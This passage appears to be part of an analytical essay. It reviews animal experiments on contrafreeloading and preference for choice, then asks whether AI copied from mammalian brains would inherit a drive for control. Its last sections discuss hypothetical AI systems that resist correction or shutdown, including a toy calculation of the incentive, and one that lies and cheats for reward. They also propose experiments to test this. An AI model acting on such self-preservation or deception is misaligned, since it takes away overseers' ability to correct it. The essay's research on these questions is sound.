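Most of these animals did some work. Thirty of the dogs approached the mat first at least once, but on average the dogs did so at only 26% of meals. The exception was a dog called Karma, who approached the mat first at 8 of her 10 meals. A dog with no preference would have about a 1 in 18 chance of doing so at 8 or more meals out of 10, so even Karma may not have preferred the mat.

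Smith and colleagues suggest that animals contrafreeload when the task feels like play, so they expected more of it from kea than from grey parrots, which are less playful. Each kea chose the lidded cup on 39% to 50% of trials, compared with 26% to 36% for three of the four greys. From this they concluded that kea contrafreeloaded more on this task. But the fourth grey chose the lidded cup on 87% of trials, which raises the greys' average to between 44% and 46%, about the same as the kea's 44%. With walnuts, the kea chose the nut in its shell on only 8% of trials, while two of the five greys preferred it and a third bird chose it about half the time. The results therefore don't show that the more playful species works more for food.

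The kea cared more about the food than about opening lids. They chose the lidded cup on 90% of trials when it held the better food and on 8% when it held the worse one. When both cups were empty, they chose the lidded one 67% of the time. They may have enjoyed removing the lid, but they could also have been looking for food, since an open cup is visibly empty and a closed one might not be. A kea called Bruce opened the lid on 18 of the trials with identical food and left the food uneaten on 13 of them, so he, at least, wasn't always opening lids to get food.

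### Ancestry, foraging habits, domestication or test design

If contrafreeloading followed ancestry, closely related species should behave alike. Maned wolves are in the dog family, but unlike the pet dogs, they showed considerable interest in food that took more effort. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, they got half their diet from food scattered in vegetation rather than from a tray.

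Chickens and their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, are even closer relatives. Rothkoff and colleagues report that White Leghorns, a breed selected for laying eggs, contrafreeload and explore less than junglefowl. If experimenters raise both kinds of bird in the same way, any difference is probably at least partly genetic. But the genes wouldn't necessarily act through a desire for control, since genes that made a bird hungrier or less active could also reduce contrafreeloading.

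Domestication in general doesn't explain the difference well. *Activity, social and sexual behaviour in Red Junglefowl* reports that White Leghorns explore less than both junglefowl and the Swedish bantam, an older domestic breed. Junglefowl that researchers bred for low fear of humans grew larger than fearful ones but did not explore less. Breeding for egg production may matter more than breeding for tameness, perhaps because hens that lay many eggs have less energy to spare. These comparisons measured exploration, though, not working for food. Some domestic chickens do seem to prefer working for food. Rothkoff and colleagues list *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens*, a study of birds kept for meat, among the experiments that found this preference.

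Delgado and colleagues suggest that a species' foraging habits matter. Cats often wait for prey, so they may gain less from checking food sources than animals that search widely. Information primacy leads to the same prediction. Dogs don't fit this prediction well. *Overweight and Obesity in Dogs and Cats*, a 2026 review, describes ambushing or chasing as common dog strategies, and feral dogs also scavenge, yet the pet dogs mostly chose the tray. Rothkoff and colleagues suggest that pets have little reason to explore because their owners feed them reliably. This can't be the whole explanation, since laboratory rats also get regular meals and many contrafreeload.

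A plastic puzzle is also a poor substitute for hunting. Delgado and colleagues note that cats will stop eating to hunt more prey, so a cat that won't scoop food out of a plastic tunnel may still be willing to work for food by hunting.

The measure can also change the result. Tao and colleagues called a budgerigar a strong contrafreeloader if it spent more than half its time at the harder container. Four of the 17 cats would also meet that rule, having spent between 66% and 87% of their time at the puzzle. But food in a puzzle takes longer to eat, so extra time there doesn't show that a cat prefers it. One cat, Benedict, spent 87% of his time at the puzzle but never ate from it first, and he ate 83 grams from both the puzzle and the tray.

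Measuring the share of food eaten from each feeder has a different problem, because an animal that empties both gets half its food from each, whichever it prefers. Fourteen of the dogs finished everything at every meal, so this measure could not have shown their preference. Recording which feeder an animal approaches first avoids this problem, but the animal might approach only to sniff.

The budgerigar result is particularly hard to compare with the others. Tao and colleagues' overall figures include trials in which a bird chose between shavings and shavings sealed with plastic wrap, so neither container offered free food. In trials with a sealed container, untrained birds spent time at it on 37 occasions and failed to reach the food on 27 of them, so the time they spent there often earned them no food.

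The table can't show which species likes working for food most because the tasks and measures differ so much. A fairer comparison would adjust the task until each species needed about the same time to get a bite, train every animal equally on both feeders, and refill the feeders so that neither ran out. If cats still worked less than parrots, foraging habits would become a more convincing explanation.

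### Animals that no one has tested

All the animals in these experiments had already experienced useful choices. Animals without that experience would be hard to find, because a young animal that can move learns constantly that one direction leads to warmth or food and another doesn't. Preventing all such experience would probably damage its development. Experimenters could more realistically control whether having two options helps or harms a chick, as in the experiment proposed earlier. They could also test newly hatched chicks before the chicks have had much experience.

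Researchers have also not tested the same animals for all three behaviours: preferring a choice, resisting imposed events and working for food they could get free. If one drive produced all three, an animal that showed one strongly should tend to show the others strongly too. There would be little reason to expect this if the behaviours had unrelated motives.

The kea provide a small test of this idea, because the same eight birds did two contrafreeloading tasks. Blofeld and Bruce chose the lidded cup most often, on 18 of 36 trials, but never chose a walnut in its shell. Harley Quinn chose the shell most often, on 5 of 20 trials, but was among the three birds that chose the lid least. Across all eight birds, the correlation between the tasks was about −0.4. This could easily be chance with so few birds, but the results show no sign of a general liking for work.

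A proper test would need many more animals. Suppose the true correlation between preferring choice and contrafreeloading is 0.6, but each test is so noisy that repeating it on the same animals gives a correlation of only 0.5. The measured correlation would then be about 0.3, and researchers would need about 85 animals for an 80% chance of detecting it. This is more than twice the number of dogs in Rothkoff and colleagues' experiment and about ten times the number of kea.

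Very few studies cover animals other than mammals and birds. Englund and Cronin say that most research on choice and control has used primates, and call for work on reptiles, amphibians, fish and invertebrates. Of the 21 entries in Rothkoff and colleagues' table of species, only the Siamese fighting fish is neither a mammal nor a bird. The experiment they cite for it, by Baenninger and Mattleman in 1973, used a free mirror rather than free food. Fighting fish display at their reflections, so the result may be weak evidence of how they would treat food.

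### Unpublished results and inaccurate citations

Unpublished results could distort this record. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a different species, and none of the species has a real preference for choice. With the usual 5% significance threshold, about one laboratory will find a preference by chance. If that laboratory and only three others publish, a quarter of the published studies will report a preference.

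A null result from an unfamiliar species is hard to interpret, which gives researchers a reason not to publish it. A lizard that ignores two coloured keys may not care about choice, or it may not understand the keys, so a journal might reasonably find the result uninformative. If laboratories drop such results but publish the occasional success, a preference that arose separately several times could look like one that all vertebrates share. Englund and Cronin suggest that bias in research and publication may already affect what is known about primates.

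Research on contrafreeloading is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because the results from cats, dogs and kea have all been published. But Smith and colleagues note that some researchers consider contrafreeloading so unlikely that any evidence of it is interesting. This could encourage authors to describe weak results as positive.

An earlier preprint of the budgerigar study, *Contrafreeloading and Its Influencing Factors in Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulates)* (2024), concluded that the birds tended to contrafreeload. It based this on birds that had not been deprived of food beforehand, which chose the harder container 10 times out of 18. Choosing at random would produce at least 10 such choices about 41% of the time. The published version reports 31 such choices out of 56, says this is not a significant preference, and describes the birds' contrafreeloading as intermediate.

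Summaries can introduce further errors. Rothkoff and colleagues write that rats would rather press a lever for food than receive it at the same rate without pressing, and they cite both Singh and Morgan. But Morgan found the opposite, and Rothkoff and colleagues' own table lists his experiment as showing no preference for earned food. The table also lists kea as preferring earned food, although none of the eight kea tested did.

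These errors make a preference for work look more widespread than it is. UC Davis' announcement of the cat study, *Study Finds ‘Contrafreeloading’ Rare in Domestic Cats*, said that most animals prefer to work for their food, but Rothkoff and colleagues' table doesn't support this. It lists preference as not assessed for nine of the 21 species. Excluding the kea, only ten species have at least one positive result, and rats, pigs and chickens have negative results as well.

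Journals could reduce these problems by accepting experiments for publication before anyone knows the results. For lizards or fish, the experimental plan should include a task the animals must pass first, such as choosing a key that gives more food over one that gives less. If they passed but showed no preference for choice, that result would be much more informative than a failure to respond to the keys.

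## What an artificial system copied from a mammalian brain would inherit

Some researchers want to build artificial intelligence by copying how mammalian brains work. If mammals have a drive for control, a system built this way might have one too, and it might object when people tried to correct it or switch it off. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Animals have a drive for control.
2. Inherited circuitry produces this drive.
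3. A copy of the brain would include that circuitry.
4. The circuitry would work the same way in a system with a different body and different training.

The animal experiments bear on the first two premises and leave both in doubt. Even someone who finds every premise likely should be less sure of the conclusion than of any single premise. If the first has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70% chance given those before it, the chance that all four are true is 24%. Even if the argument fails, an artificial system could still learn to like control in training.

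The other two premises depend on which parts of the brain engineers copy.

### Parts that learn and parts that reward

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks engineers could copy how mammals learn without copying what mammals want. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, contains learning algorithms that start out random and improve with experience. The *steering subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that, among other things, supply rewards.

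When a rat presses a lever and gets sugar, the steering subsystem treats the sweet taste as a reward, and the learning subsystem becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it. With a different reward, the same learning subsystem would learn to do something else. Similarly, a reinforcement learning program in AI tries actions and comes to favour those that score well on a *reward function*, a rule that programmers write. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes this function as a slot in the code that programmers can fill with whatever they want.

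Designers might copy the learning subsystem but design the steering subsystem themselves, because a liking for sugar wouldn't help the system do the job they want. The steering subsystem may also be harder to copy. Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* describes one view of the cortex, in which roughly the same arrangement of neurons repeats millions of times. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, have many small components with specific functions. He guesses that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry behind 80% of human social behaviour.

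Byrnes himself worries about what engineers would leave out of the copy, which is almost the reverse of the copying argument. In the scenario in his 2026 essay, engineers have worked out how the cortex produces intelligence, but they haven't given their system human-like social drives. Without them, the system lies and cheats to get its reward and doesn't care what happens to people.

Byrnes's division of the brain is a hypothesis that some scientists dispute. He names Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus as advocates of *evolved modularity*, the view that the brain is a collection of specialised, innate abilities. If this is true of the cortex, engineers who copied it might copy inherited preferences without noticing. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises Byrnes's account as a remarkable synthesis, but this praise is not an independent test of it.

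In male rats, the circuit that detects control is in the part of the brain where Byrnes expects to find learning algorithms, but the serotonin neurons it inhibits are in the brainstem. Together, his division of the brain and the rat experiments suggest that a copy of the learning subsystem alone might detect control but have no stress response for control to reduce. Even a copy of the whole circuit might detect control without wanting it.

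### Whether control is an inherited reward

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, a blogger on AI and neuroscience, disagree about whether brains have an innate drive for empowerment, by which they mean roughly having many options in the future. This is looser than the mathematical measure of the same name.

Byrnes thinks there is no innate drive to keep options open, because an infant can't work out which actions would leave it with more options. In his view, inherited circuits respond to much simpler things. The human brainstem's face detector, for example, detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Evolution could have given people a set of simple drives that tend to preserve their options, such as a fear of heights. They would learn the rest from experience, as Byrnes says he learned to like money by using it to get other things.

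Cannell replies that infants do learn from a general signal that rewards having options. He thinks they learn from it to control their limbs, then to influence their parents, and later to seek status. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that even fun comes from empowerment, but treats sexual attraction and the related mechanisms of love and empathy as exceptions.

The third premise depends on whether Cannell or Byrnes is right. If Cannell is right, a liking for control is part of how the brain learns, so engineers who copied the brain's learning would probably copy the liking too. If Byrnes is right, a copy of the learning subsystem would seek control only when it had learned that control was useful.

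The animal evidence doesn't settle this. Abbott's rats made no effort to keep a lever that ended shocks, which seems to count against a strong general desire for control. But ending a shock a fraction of a second earlier hardly changes what a rat can do afterwards, so Cannell could answer that the lever offered very little empowerment.

### How far brain emulation has come

Engineers wouldn't have to decide which parts of a brain to copy if they could simulate all of it neuron by neuron, which is called *whole-brain emulation*. A perfect emulation of an adult rat's brain would include its inherited reward circuits and everything the rat had learned, so the third premise would automatically be true.

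No one is close to copying a rat's brain into an artificial system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Much of the recent publicity has been about fruit flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain from its *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. They gave every neuron the same properties and based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, activating the model's taste neurons accurately predicted which neurons a fly needs to start feeding.

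In 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had released the brain model but not the part that connects it to the body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that the original scan left out the fly's body, so the team couldn't trace the real motor neurons and instead linked brain signals to movement patterns from a body model. The article also reports that the brain model can't form long-term memories because it has no mechanism for changing its connections.

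A newer connectome includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a body. People quickly used it to make virtual flies that seemed to play video games. Mineault stresses that no one has uploaded a fly. The creator of one demonstration, in which a virtual fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the system had overlearned a single track and made little use of visual input.

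A model that can't form long-term memories couldn't take the tests that researchers have given pigeons, because a bird in a concurrent-chains test has to learn where each key leads. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but a mouse brain has 70 million neurons, about 560 times as many as the fly model. Mineault adds that function depends on wiring in flies, whereas much of it depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

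A connectome also omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. These details could affect how an animal responds to control, since female rats benefited from control only when researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor. An emulation of a male rat with the right wiring but the wrong response to dopamine might therefore react to control as a female does.

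### Copying only the useful parts

Researchers are more likely to copy part of a brain than all of it, at least in the near term. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, considers several ways to do this, including emulating the brain's architecture and how it processes information, building sensory and motor systems modelled on brain data and bodies, and fine-tuning existing AI systems on brain data. The roadmap suggests that copying the brain might make AI safer because humans explore the world safely and can cooperate.

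An engineer who copied the brain's architecture would copy an inherited drive for control only if that drive was built into the architecture. A system that learned to imitate recordings of animals could pick up their preferences whatever the cause. For example, a system that imitated a pigeon pecking its favourite key might peck that key too, even if neither cared about control.

Designers could also edit the drives they copied. Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude, teenage rebellion, rage and lust for power. He thinks the circuits behind schadenfreude and compassion are separate enough for designers to weaken schadenfreude and strengthen compassion, but he warns that other good and bad instincts may be inseparable. A drive for control might be hard to remove if it shared circuitry with curiosity, which designers have good reasons to keep.

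### A different body and upbringing

Even an exact copy of a reward circuit might produce different behaviour in an artificial system. Byrnes points out that human drives have always operated in people who grew up in human bodies and cultures, at human speed. People could predict an artificial system's behaviour from their own if it were like a human in every respect, but he expects such systems to differ in many ways, so designers will have to understand how drives and experience combine to produce behaviour.

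An artificial system that copied a reward circuit from a rat might not inherit the circuit's function. Suppose that instead of a drive for control, evolution gave rats a small reward whenever something changes within half a second of their own movement. This would usually reward a rat for affecting its surroundings. A program with the same circuit that sends emails and waits hours for replies would never get the reward, however much influence it had. Another program with the circuit could get the reward constantly by switching a pixel on and off.

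Upbringing could also matter. Rats from bare cages learned to work for food they could have had free, while rats from enriched cages didn't. If rearing can change behaviour this much within a species, engineers can't assume that a copied circuit will have the same effect after training on text or computer games.

### What each explanation implies

The possible explanations for an animal's preference make different predictions about artificial systems. The table gives inferences from those explanations, not results from experiments on AI.

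| Explanation of the animal's preference | Accurate emulation of an adult animal | Copy of the learning subsystem alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited drive | Carries over with the reward circuitry | Absent, if the drive is in the steering subsystem |
| Learned value of options | Carries over at first | Arises if options pay during training |
| Information seeking | Carries over with whatever rewards exploration | Arises if designers reward exploration or it proves useful |
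| Side effect of the test | No reason to expect a liking for control | No reason to expect a liking for control |

A system can learn to prefer having a choice without being copied from a brain. Suppose a program can fetch files from one server that works 90% of the time, or from a site that lets it choose between two such servers. If the servers fail independently, at least one of the two works 99% of the time. Any program that learns well should come to prefer the site with two servers. If the servers never failed during training, the program would have no basis for learning this preference.

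A learned preference for extra options may also last longer in a machine than in an animal. An animal that keeps learning should lose the preference once extra options stop being useful, but a program that stops learning after training could keep it indefinitely, even on a network where every server works.

Designers have their own reasons to include a motive to seek information. Byrnes notes a large literature showing that curiosity is important for machine-learning systems' abilities. But a curious system wouldn't necessarily seek control. Rats preferred predictable shocks to preventable ones, and a system that valued information highly might similarly give up control to get it.

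### From liking options to resisting oversight

None of these explanations shows that a system would try to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. A typical pigeon picks free choice about 52.5% of the time when the food is equal. In the 2005 experiment, the birds had no way to stop the experimenters from removing the yellow key, so the result can't show whether they would have tried.

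The usual argument that AI might resist oversight is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek it even without an inherited drive to do so. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes gives the example of a system that wants only paperclips. It would try to keep people from changing this goal, because if it stopped wanting paperclips, there would be fewer of them. People object to manipulation partly because they are still working out what they want, but this system would not have that reason. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the leading arguments that AI will seek power. If those arguments fail, pigeons' mild preference for two keys over one is not enough to replace them.

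In a toy calculation, a liking for choice adds only 5% to a system's existing reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the system gets 1 point for each task and 0.05 points more when it can choose how to do it. If it values each task 0.1% less than the one before, staying switched on is worth about 1,000 points from the tasks and 50 from the choices.

The liking for choice would matter more if the system had only one task but could keep making choices afterwards. Finishing the task would be worth 1 point, while the later choices could be worth nearly 50. If the system valued each choice 10% less than the one before, all its choices together would be worth only 0.5 points. So a weak preference could give a system a substantial reason to resist shutdown if it planned far enough ahead and wanted little else. The animal experiments measured what animals did when offered a choice, but did not test whether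 they would act now to protect choices much later.

A system copied from a mammalian brain might also inherit drives that lead it to accept oversight. Byrnes wants to adapt two human rewards, one for other people's happiness and one for their approval. He thinks the reward for approval can lead people to take pride in being honest and following norms. He worries that this might fail in a system so powerful that no one could catch it misbehaving. He concludes that motives strong enough to hold even then are possible but won't arise automatically.

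To test whether a liking for options causes resistance to oversight, researchers could train systems that differ only in how much reward they get for having a choice. If systems given a larger reward for choice tried to block correction more often, the liking would probably be a cause. They would also have to vary how far ahead the systems planned, since the calculation suggests that this could matter more than the size of the reward.

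Researchers could adapt the replayed task orders from the monkey experiments. One overseer would take over the system's decisions but always choose what the system would have chosen, while another would sometimes choose differently. A system that valued only good results should accept the first overseer and might resist the second. If it also resisted the first, even when doing so reduced its other rewards, that would be much better evidence that it valued making the decisions itself. To find out whether the copied reward circuit was responsible, the researchers would give versions with and without it the same training and repeat the test on both.
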